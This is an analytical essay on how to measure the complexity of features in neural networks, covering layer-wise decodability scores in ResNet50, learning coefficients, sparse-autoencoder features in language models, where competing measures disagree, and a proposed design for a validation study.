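The group trained a ResNet50 for 90 epochs (passes through the data) on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The network reached 78.9% accuracy. They extracted features from its second-to-last layer using non-negative matrix factorisation. Like an SAE, this method rewrites activations as a sum of directions, but it uses no negative numbers. They found ten features per category, or 10,000 in total, which is about five times the number of neurons. When they replaced the layer's activations with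 these sums, more than 99% of the network's predictions stayed the same.

They calculated K for each feature on 20,000 images. Because 10,000 features were too many to inspect by eye, they grouped similar directions into 150 clusters and examined 30 that covered the range of complexity.

| Complexity | Examples of clusters |
|---|---|
| Low | sky, sea, lines, blurred backgrounds, watermarks |
| Medium | low-resolution pictures, people, trademarks |
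| High | ears, curves, insect legs, whiskers |

This ranking does not follow how abstract the patterns are. The whisker cluster scores higher than the cluster for low picture quality, even though a whisker is a concrete object and low quality is a property of the whole image. Fel and colleagues point out that whiskers and insect legs are both thin filaments, which neural networks are known to have trouble tracing. However, people named the clusters after seeing what they contained, so the clusters are illustrations rather than a test.

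The activations of complex features also varied more than those of simple features when the group added random noise to the images. Complex features were less redundant, so hiding some of the layer's neurons removed more of the information about them. Complexity had no clear relationship with whether a feature was concentrated in one neuron or spread over many.

### How simple features reach the last layers

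All 10,000 features came from the end of the network, so it may seem odd that some of them are simple. The explanation lies in ResNet50's residual connections. Each block of layers computes

f_{ℓ+1}(x) = f_ℓ(x) + g_ℓ(f_ℓ(x))

The first term is the residual connection, which copies the block's input forward unchanged, and the second is what the block adds. Fel and colleagues measured how closely each term's activations matched the final values of the 100 simplest and the 100 most complex features. From about the third block onwards, the copied term held nearly all the information about the simple features. For the complex features, both terms gained information gradually. They found the same trend when they measured similarity with V-information, using a different ResNet50 and a different set of features.

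The result follows partly from how Fel and colleagues chose the features, and they call it expected. A feature gets a low K only if early layers reveal it and later layers still do, and copying is the easiest way for a network to keep it. Even so, the result means that a unit's layer is a poor substitute for its complexity. This probably applies to language models too. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which most features of the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, changed little from layer to layer. A study's average complexity for later layers may therefore include many simple features that the network built much earlier.

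### Training time and importance

To find out when each feature became available during training, Fel and colleagues took the features of the finished network and tried to predict them from the second-to-last layer at every earlier epoch. Their score has the same form as K, but averages over epochs instead of layers:

Λ = 1 − average over epochs of I_V(fₙ at that epoch → z)

A feature with a low Λ was readable early in training. The correlation between Λ and K was close to 0.5, so features that need more layers also tend to appear later. The true relationship may be weaker, because both scores depend on how well linear predictors fit the feature. A feature they fit poorly, for example because its activations are noisy, will look both complex and late.

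The group also measured each feature's importance. The network's score for a category is a weighted sum of feature activations, and a feature's importance is the average size of its term in that sum. After the first epoch, importance had no visible relationship with complexity. After the last epoch, the important features were mostly simple. Low variance is unlikely to fully explain this relationship. A feature that varies little has a high K and usually contributes little to the score, which could produce such a relationship by itself, but it should have done so after the first epoch as well.

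The complex features still matter as a group. When Fel and colleagues removed features from the network, starting with the most complex, its performance dropped noticeably.

Fel and colleagues also extracted a new set of 10,000 features at every epoch. Average complexity rose quickly and then levelled off, but surprisingly it fell among the most important 1% of features. They compare this to sedimentation, with the network gradually moving the features it relies on most into earlier layers. There are at least two other explanations. The top 1% can contain different features at each epoch, so the network may have come to rely on features that were already simple. Following the same features from epoch to epoch would help to check this. K is also least accurate early in training, when the layers do not yet represent features linearly, so the early scores may be too high, a problem the researchers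 acknowledge.

### Other networks and language models

These results come from one convolutional network, designed in 2015 and trained on one schedule. Each unit in the early layers of a convolutional network receives input from only a small patch of the image, which builds in some of the progression from simple to complex. Vision transformers don't have this restriction, and *From Colors to Classes* (2025) looked for a similar progression in them. The study scored the complexity of each neuron's five top-activating images with an automatic tool and averaged the scores by layer. Complexity rose steadily in every model except DINOv2, where it peaked in the middle layers, dipped, and rose again at the end. But this score measures the images, as compression did for the monkeys' neurons, and a complex image can activate a unit whose pattern takes very little processing to extract.

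Studies of language models have found parallels to the training result. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, used crosscoders to track features through training and found that most began to form around a specific point, while more complex patterns emerged later. In the Pythia model that Bayazit and colleagues studied, the shift towards abstract features continued after the model's accuracy had levelled off. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) fitted linear probes at every depth and training step of a transformer trained on sequences with hidden parse trees. Each stage of learning coincided with the variables it required becoming linearly readable.

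*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses scores closely related to K. Its probes read each layer of a language model to distinguish between paired texts that differ in moral content, sentiment or syntax. The onset layer is the first at which a probe is at least 60% accurate, and dividing it by the number of layers gives the "encoding depth". On the study's harder set of moral examples, a probe also had to beat a predictor based on word counts by at least ten percentage points, so that vocabulary alone could not explain its accuracy. A similar control would be useful for K. However, the researchers chose the distinctions in advance, so the scores describe those distinctions, not the patterns that individual units detect.

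One result appears to contradict the progression from simple to complex. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) measured how many directions each layer's activations effectively used while models of four sizes learned eight tasks. In all 32 combinations of size and task, this number collapsed most in the final layers during learning, and the paper presents this as inconsistent with features building up from the early layers. But the number of directions a whole layer uses doesn't measure how readable a single feature is, so both results could be correct.

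Averaging over all layers is riskier in a language model if the features don't all come from the end. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that probes could easily identify a word from a model's early layers but less easily from later ones, while inflection, such as whether a noun is plural, remained readable throughout. Under K, the word's identity would count as more complex than its inflection only because the information fades in later layers. *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) also reports that concepts unexpectedly become active again across layers. Averaging only up to the unit's layer, or using the onset layer, would reduce this problem.

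A probe's accuracy also depends on which part of a layer it reads. In the middle layers, *Model Internal Sleuthing* recovered word identity with an accuracy of about 0.6 to 0.9 from the residual stream, but only 0.2 to 0.4 from the outputs of the attention heads, which move information between tokens.

### The example detectors

At a language model's input, before any layer has run, the activations identify the current token but contain nothing about the text before it. This makes R² at the input easy to calculate for the example detectors. Suppose that a detector's activation is either 0 or 1, that its token makes up a small fraction q of the text, and that the detector is active on a fraction r of the token's occurrences. The variance of the activation is then about qr. The best prediction without context is r at every occurrence of the token, which leaves an error of qr(1 − r). Therefore

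R² ≈ 1 − qr(1 − r) / qr = r

R² at the input is thus the same r that separates token detectors from units that need context. The table assumes that 20% of uses of "left" are political and that 1% of uses of "to" follow a form of "expect". The values for the four layers after the input are invented.

| Invented detector | R² at the input | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
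| Advertisement, colour and mixed detectors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Expect-to detector | 0.01 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Political-left detector | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

K is highest for the political-left detector, which a person would probably also rank first, and responding to three unrelated tokens does not raise K for the mixed detector. But K cannot distinguish the colour detector from the advertisement detector, because recognising a handful of tokens takes no more processing than recognising one. K also depends on the sample, because r does, and would fall towards 0 for the political-left detector in a collection of political speeches.

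### How many weights a feature depends on

K measures how many layers a feature needs, but not how much of each layer it uses. A different approach measures how precisely training had to set the network's weights for the feature to work. It adapts the local learning coefficient (LLC), which *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) proposed as a complexity measure for whole networks.

The slight changes to a trained network's weights that raise the loss by less than a small amount ε form a region of weight space. As ε shrinks, the region's volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is the LLC. Three invented networks, each with two weights, w₁ and w₂, show how this works.

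| Rise in loss | Region where the rise is below ε | λ |
|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | a disc with an area of πε | 1 |
| w₁² | a strip with a width of 2ε^(1/2) | ½ |
| w₁⁴ | a strip with a width of 2ε^(1/4) | ¼ |

In the first network, both weights need exact values, and the LLC, λ, is half the number of weights. In the second, w₂ has no effect, so λ drops to ½. In the third, even w₁ can change somewhat before the loss rises much. Twice the LLC is therefore a kind of effective number of weights. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) explains that λ is exactly half the number of weights in classical statistical models but usually lower in neural networks, because many changes to their weights leave the output the same.

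Two researchers have applied this idea to single features. Their feature-targeted LLC replaces the network's usual loss with the average squared change in the feature itself:

loss(w) = average over texts of (activation with weights w − activation with the trained weights)²

A high value means the feature depends on precise settings of many weights. A second, "behavioural" version puts the altered activation back into the original network and measures how much its next-token predictions change. Both versions were applied to 500 SAE features from layer 9 of GPT-2 Small and to 500 random directions in the same layer.

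| Version | Mean for SAE features | Mean for random directions | Errors with the best single cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the feature | 60.67 | 21.90 | 0.4% |
| Change in the network's predictions | 52.74 | 47.80 | 8.5% |

Real features had higher values than random directions, even though a random direction mixes many features and might be expected to depend on the weights behind all of them. The researchers suggest that every direction picks up some background influence from correlated features, and that a real feature also depends on weights dedicated to it. An ablation test separated the two groups almost as well, with a 1% error rate.

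A commenter on the work considered random directions a weak baseline. A layer's activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so a random direction may be unlike anything the network normally uses. Almost any measure would then easily beat this baseline. Fairer comparisons would use random combinations of SAE features, or directions from one real activation to another.

Even with a better baseline, separating features from non-features would not show that the LLC ranks features by complexity. Another commenter proposed a more direct test, checking whether features for single input tokens have low LLCs, since the network needs hardly any computation to produce them. The commenter also doubted the estimates, because in earlier trials the numerical method had sometimes given obviously wrong values, even when it ranked networks correctly. The researchers had to choose the settings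 by hand and modify the loss to get stable estimates. They agreed that simpler cases with known answers were the right next step.

Among the SAE features, the LLC had a correlation of 0.47 with the effect of ablation on the network's predictions, so features that depended on more weights tended to matter more. In ResNet50, features with a high K mattered less. The two studies differ too much for these results to contradict each other, but the results are a reason not to treat K and the LLC as measures of the same property.

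### Hard to state and hard to compute

Fel and colleagues relate K to Levin complexity, a variant of Kolmogorov complexity that includes running time. For a program written in bits,

Levin complexity = length of the program + log₂(number of steps it takes)

with the program chosen to make the total as small as possible. They argue that length and running time are closely linked in neural networks, because larger networks also need more computation. For individual patterns, however, the two can come apart.

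A unit that detects numbers with exactly two prime factors has a short description, but checking a long number takes a lot of arithmetic. Detecting 500 unrelated product codes, each a single token, takes little processing even though the description needs 500 entries. A linear predictor with enough dimensions could recover the pattern directly from the input, so the pattern's K would be close to 0. Levin complexity would still rank the product codes as complex because it adds a program's length to the logarithm of its running time, so running a million times as long adds only about 20 bits.

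A whole network can also have a short description but take a lot of computation to run. *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in Vision Transformers* (2025) reports that a few blocks of layers, applied repeatedly, can replace the full stack of layers in a vision transformer. This makes the description much shorter but leaves the amount of computation unchanged.

The LLC belongs on the description side of this distinction. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) links a low λ to a network that can be compressed well below its number of weights. The product-code unit would therefore be a good test case. Its K should be close to 0, but its feature-targeted LLC should increase as the list grows, because each new code adds weights that have to be right.

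## Whether the measures agree and what distorts them

Two measures of complexity can both work correctly and still rank the same units in opposite orders. The table lists the scores of the five example detectors, including K, the score for processing, which is partly based on invented figures.

| Invented detector | Mean word length | Distinct tokens | Entropy (bits) | Minimal context (tokens) | Description components | K | Anthropic scale |
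|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement detector | 13 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Expect-to detector | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.21 | 3 |
| Colour detector | 4.5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Political-left detector | 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 or more | 2 | 0.40 | 1 or 4 |
| Mixed detector | about 2.3 | 3 | 1.58 | 1 | 3 | 0 | no suitable level |

### Where the rankings reverse

Five detectors make ten pairs. Two measures can be compared by counting the pairs they rank in opposite orders, leaving out pairs that are tied on either measure. The counts below treat the political-left detector as needing more context than the expect-to detector, since it often does.

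| Measures compared | Pairs that both separate | Pairs in opposite orders |
|---|---|---|
| Word length and description components | 8 | 7 |
| Word length and minimal context | 7 | 5 |
| Entropy and minimal context | 4 | 4 |
| Description components and minimal context | 6 | 2 |
| K and minimal context | 7 | 0 |

Word length is responsible for most of the reversals, and it corresponds to none of the five meanings of "complex".

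Entropy and minimal context are both right about all four detectors, but they give opposite orders every time because entropy measures the variety of tokens a detector accepts and minimal context measures how much context it needs. The colour and mixed detectors accept several tokens and need no context, while the expect-to and political-left detectors accept one token and need context.

Both reversals between description components and minimal context involve the mixed detector. For the other detectors, a component is a condition, but the mixed detector's three components are alternatives, so its count reflects variety. Counting only the conditions in the longest alternative removes both reversals.

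Abstraction explains why the colour detector gets a 3 on Anthropic's scale and the advertisement detector a 1, although the two tie on minimal context, components and K. The expect-to detector also gets a 3, but because of its conditions. The colour detector ranks above the expect-to detector on entropy and below it on minimal context, and their shared score of 3 doesn't show either difference.

K and minimal context never conflict for these detectors, but only because reading context is the one difficult thing they have to do. A unit that detects numbers with exactly two prime factors might need only one token of context but a lot of computation.

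These examples are all invented units, chosen as difficult cases. If the five properties increase together in real networks, even a crude measure would correlate with a good one.

### Depth as a test

Researchers usually check a measure on real units by testing whether its score rises from early layers to late ones. The score does rise for the labels that Geva and colleagues' students assigned, for the number of components in semantic regexes, and for the number of token types in the clinical model. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* treats the rise in token types as a measurement of growing abstraction.

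Checking whether average complexity scores rise in later layers is a weak test of a measure, because a unit's layer is only where a researcher recorded it. Networks carry simple features forward, so even a perfect measure would give many low scores in late layers. Nobody knows how much the average should rise, so any rise counts as a success.

Many other things change with depth. In the largest OPT model, the share of neurons that are never active differs greatly between layers. In the clinical model, the reconstruction quality of the sparse autoencoders (SAEs) followed a U-shaped curve across depth. If layer 6 lies near the bottom of that curve, as the study's discussion suggests, some of its features may respond to more token types because the SAE there fits the model less well.

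Layer averages can make a score look accurate even when it can't distinguish simple features from complex ones in the same layer. Suppose the score and the true complexity of features both rise by a tenth of a standard deviation per layer over 12 layers, but are unrelated within each layer. With 1,000 features per layer, the correlation between their layer averages would be about 0.99, even though the correlation would be about 0.11 over all 12,000 features and 0 within any one layer.

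Trusting a score because it rises in later layers is also circular if the rise is then used as evidence that those layers detect more complex patterns. The rise supports that claim only if the score already measures complexity. Researchers' expectations can also keep them from rejecting a measure that fails to show the expected trend. When the compression of monkey prototypes showed no difference between stages of the visual system, Rose and colleagues had good technical explanations. Researchers are less likely to look for such explanations when the trend is the one they expect.

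Depth does provide one firm prediction, which is that units at a language model's input need no context. A measure of context that shows otherwise is faulty, but passing this test provides very little evidence of how well the measure ranks units in layers 5 and 6.

### Training time as a test

A score's rise during training is similarly weak evidence that it measures complexity. Networks tend to learn frequent patterns first, so a score that only tracked the rarity of words could rise too.

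The 2025 crosscoder study by Bayazit and colleagues gives the most detailed picture of such a rise, following token detectors as they turn into grammatical ones. It covers the middle layer of Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM, three language models with about a billion parameters each. A crosscoder is useful here because SAEs trained separately on each snapshot learn partly different features, so matching them is error-prone, as *Learning to Read Out* (2026) explains.

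Bayazit and colleagues selected features by their effect on subject–verb agreement. For example, after "The octopi", a model should prefer "have" to "has". A feature's indirect effect, IE, is the change in the model's relative preference for the wrong verb when the feature's activation becomes 0. The researchers estimated it from gradients. They then calculated what share of the feature's total effect belongs to each snapshot:

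share for snapshot 1 = |IE₁| / (|IE₁| + |IE₂| + |IE₃|)

In Pythia, the share for the "-ans" feature fell from 0.53 after 1 billion training tokens to 0.33 after 4 billion and 0.15 after 286 billion. At the same points in training, the share for the feature for nouns formed from verbs rose from 0.00 to 0.18 and then to 0.82.

The researchers wrote the descriptions themselves, but without seeing these shares, so a belief that late features are more abstract could not easily have influenced what they wrote. They also rated each feature's complexity from 0 to 1, based on how broad its topic is and whether it responds to diverse tokens, so the rating combines abstraction with variety. The study's tables include the descriptions but not the ratings.

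Those tables contain several exceptions to the trend. Of the nine features specific to Pythia's last snapshot, two detect newlines. Of the seven specific to OLMo's last snapshot, three detect newlines and two have no description. Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that OLMo may keep more of its surface-level detectors. A feature for nouns formed from verbs appeared late in Pythia, but OLMo's is specific to the earliest of the three snapshots. In BLOOM's comparison for English and French, one of the six features specific to the last snapshot detects punctuation, and the other five have no description.

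The selection also limits the conclusion, because features that help a model choose between "has" and "have" could become more grammatical even if the layer's other features do not.

A crosscoder also gives each feature a single activation on a given token, shared by all the snapshots, so the feature has one set of top examples and one complexity score. Only its strength or effect can vary over time. The method can show complex features replacing simple ones, but it can't show a single unit broadening from responding to one word to responding to a category.

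To measure the trend, Ge and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, rate 100 randomly chosen features from Pythia-160M on a five-point scale. The ratings had a correlation of 0.309 with the training step at which each feature peaked. With 100 features, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about 0.12 and 0.48. At 0.309, timing accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in ratings. The sample excluded features that were already present in the random network before training.

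Their other evidence does not depend on a complexity score. They used simple rules to identify features that respond to the preceding token and features that respond to a repeated sequence, such as the second A in "A B … A". The preceding-token features mostly arose around steps 1,000 to 5,000, and the repetition features mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Earlier research suggests that detecting repetition builds on information about the preceding token, which is a reason to expect this order. If a measure of processing ranked the repetition features below the preceding-token features, that ranking would need an explanation.

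### Networks trained on known patterns

A better test uses patterns whose complexity is known in advance. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to report several independent properties of their inputs. They call each property a feature, meaning something they defined themselves rather than a direction found by an SAE.

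In the basic experiment, a four-layer network received 32 inputs, each 0 or 1. It had to output two features:

easy = A

hard = (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2

The easy feature copies one input. The hard feature is 1 if an odd number of four other inputs are on. The remaining 27 inputs are noise. After training, the network computed both features correctly on every new example.

The researchers then measured how strongly the second-to-last layer represented each feature. They predicted the layer's activations from the feature's value and recorded the share of the variance this explained. According to a follow-up paper by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), *Representation biases*, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%.

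Part of the gap came from the order of learning, since it narrowed when the network learned the hard feature first. The rest appears to come from the number of ways to compute the hard feature. The network may represent particular combinations of W, X, Y and Z that together determine the answer. The gap disappeared when Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first and also counted the variance explained by all these combinations.

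These experiments provide a ground truth because the researchers wrote the rules. The easy output depends on one input, while the hard output depends on whether the total of four inputs (W, X, Y and Z) is odd. A linear predictor has an R² of 1 for the easy feature and 0 for the hard one, because the total is odd half the time whatever the value of any single input. A correct measure of conditions or processing should therefore rank the hard output unit above the easy one.

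Another experiment could separate those two meanings. Transformers took sequences of letters as input and computed eight features: exact matches to sequences of one to four letters, matches to all but one letter in sequences of two to four, and whether the number of matches among four letters was odd. An exact match to four letters and an odd number of matches among four letters depend on the same amount of text, but the odd count is harder to compute. Minimal context could therefore give the two features the same score, while K should give them different scores. The experiments have no ground truth for abstraction, because nothing in them resembles a category of meaning.

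The gap in representation also affects which units researchers sample. For an SAE, leaving out a feature with 50% of the variance adds ten times as much reconstruction error as leaving out one with 5%. A small SAE could therefore omit complex features that the network computes perfectly. Neurons have a related problem. In the network with the easy and hard features, most units responded to the easy one. Even in units that carried information about the hard feature, the easy one usually explained more of the activity, especially in the most active units. Someone reading such a unit's strongest examples would probably describe only the simple pattern.

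No fixed correction would work, because the bias can change direction. Networks similar to ResNet50 represented an object's shape more strongly than its colour, even though colour is easier to learn, but this bias changed when the images contained three objects. In transformers that read strings of nested brackets, the last layer of the encoder favoured nesting depth, while the decoder favoured the type of the first bracket. Deeper networks of the basic type also had larger gaps between easy and hard features. Average complexity may therefore rise or fall from layer to layer partly because the sampling bias changes.

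### Distortions that several measures share

Agreement between two measures is less convincing if the same fault affects both. Ratings, word averages, entropy and semantic regexes often all rely on a unit's top-activating examples. If those examples leave out part of the pattern, all these scores will miss it.

A sign of this fault is that a feature stays inactive on texts closely resembling its strongest examples. Tian and colleagues define a feature's sensitivity as the share of such newly written texts that activate it. Of the 1,347 highly interpretable features, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those scored 0.2 or less. Chance cannot explain so many low scores. If every feature responded to 90% of the texts, and the ten texts per feature were independent, only about two features would score 0.5 or below. The quality of the texts does not explain the scores either, since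 human judges rated 83% of genuine examples indistinguishable from the others and accepted the new texts almost as often.

One known cause of low sensitivity is absorption. For example, a mathematics feature may stay inactive on algebra because a separate algebra feature is active there. The mathematics feature's strongest examples all concern mathematics, so a rater would see one broad theme. But the feature's actual rule, "mathematics, except algebra", has an extra condition, and its variety is lower than a rater would infer from the examples.

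Sensitivity correlated at only 0.24 with interpretability scores, so selecting features that are easy to explain would not remove the problem. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in SAEs with about a million. This difference could distort comparisons of complexity between SAEs of different sizes, even if the raters made no mistakes.

Polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated patterns, are another source of false agreement. The additional patterns raise both entropy and the number of description components, so the two measures could correlate well across a sample even if no single pattern is complex. Recomputing the correlation without these units would show how much of it depended on them.

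Activation frequency inflates token counts, and it can also leave rarely active units with too few examples to study. Tian and colleagues required 15 examples in a sample of 2 million tokens, which excludes any feature that is active less than about once per 130,000 tokens. Frequency also affects how strongly a network represents a feature. In the experiments with known patterns, networks represented a feature present in 10% of the data more weakly than an equally difficult feature present in 50%.

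The choice of text also affects the measurements. The supposed reasoning features that Ma and colleagues examined generally depended less on a few tokens when the reasoning text came from mathematics problems than when it came from general questions, even in the same model and layer. This may be partly because each dataset yields a different set of features.

Finally, the score depends on the SAE. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compared stable features, which reappear when an SAE is retrained from a different random start, with unstable features, which do not. The unstable features were active less often, and their descriptions more often mentioned capital letters, punctuation or fragments of words. Descriptions of stable features more often mentioned phrases, grammatical roles and broader groups of meaning. A researcher who keeps only the features found by several SAEs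 will therefore probably report a more complex model than one who keeps every feature.

Entropy would not reliably reveal this difference, because both stable and unstable features formed clusters with low and high entropy. Stable features ranged from single words to concepts expressed in many ways, and unstable ones from punctuation to short fragments and brittle substrings. A feature for a string of letters that occurs inside hundreds of tokens could have the same entropy as a feature for a broad concept.

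### A design for a validation study

A convincing study would score the same units with every measure and compare the results with careful human ratings. It could start with 600 features, 100 from each of six layers, spread evenly over several bands of activation frequency. Half could come from one SAE and half from another trained from a different random start. With 600 features, a correlation of 0.3 would have a margin of error of about ±0.07, compared with about ±0.18 for the 100 features that Ge and colleagues rated. Another 200 features would come from an untrained copy of the network.

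At least three people would rate every feature without knowing its layer, its SAE, its other scores or whether the network was trained. They would see examples from the feature's whole range of activation, and passages where the same words don't activate the feature. After listing the patterns they found, they would rate abstraction, number of conditions and amount of context separately. Features without a coherent pattern would get no complexity score.

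Agreement between the raters limits how well any measure can do. Reliability is the share of the variation in a set of scores that is not random error, and

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of ratings × reliability of measure)

If one person's ratings have a reliability of 0.6 and the measure has a reliability of 0.8, the correlation between them would be only about 0.69 even if both tracked the same underlying complexity perfectly. Averaging three people's ratings would raise the ratings' reliability to about 0.82 and the limit on the correlation to about 0.81. Readers need both reliabilities to judge whether a low correlation comes from a poor measure or from unreliable ratings.

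The analysis would then hold word frequency and activation frequency constant. For a score x, a rating y and a frequency z, the partial correlation is

(r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

where each r is an ordinary correlation. Suppose entropy has a correlation of 0.4 with the ratings, and activation frequency has a correlation of 0.6 with entropy and 0.5 with the ratings. The partial correlation is then 0.1 / 0.69, or about 0.14, so most of the apparent agreement came from frequency. A drop like this needs careful interpretation, because complex patterns may really be more or less frequent than simple ones, and the adjustment would remove that difference too. Reporting both values, calculated within each layer, would avoid having to choose.

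Altering the inputs would check the ratings against the units' activations. If raters say that a unit requires three conditions, removing any one of them should lower its activation. If they say that it detects a category, it should stay active when the word that activated it is replaced with another member of the category. Testing units on new texts of the kind Tian and colleagues used would identify those that respond unreliably, whose results on altered inputs would mean little.

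The untrained network serves as a baseline because it has learned nothing, so raters should find few themes in it. If a score rises with depth as much there as in the trained network, the rise comes from the network's design or from the SAE. Heap and colleagues ran a version of this test on token entropy and found no comparable rise in random networks.

Researchers have carried out most of these steps separately, but often for a property other than complexity.

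| Part of the design | Closest existing work | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Units from many layers | Geva and colleagues; Boggust and colleagues | even sampling by activation frequency |
| Blind human ratings | Anthropic; Bayazit and colleagues | separate ratings for each meaning of "complex" |
| Agreement statistics | *From Input to Output*, for other judgements | agreement on complexity |
| Frequency held constant | Tian and colleagues, for sensitivity | the same for complexity scores |
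| Altered inputs | Foote and colleagues; Ma and colleagues | comparison with human complexity ratings |
| Untrained networks | Heap and colleagues | blind human ratings of complexity |
| Known patterns | Lampinen and colleagues | tests of the complexity measures themselves |

The human ratings would take the most time. At three minutes per feature, three people would need 120 hours in total to rate 800 features. A smaller study of 100 features from a single middle layer would need 15 hours of rating. It couldn't measure trends across layers, but it would show whether a quickly computed score can distinguish simple units from complex ones without relying on differences in depth.
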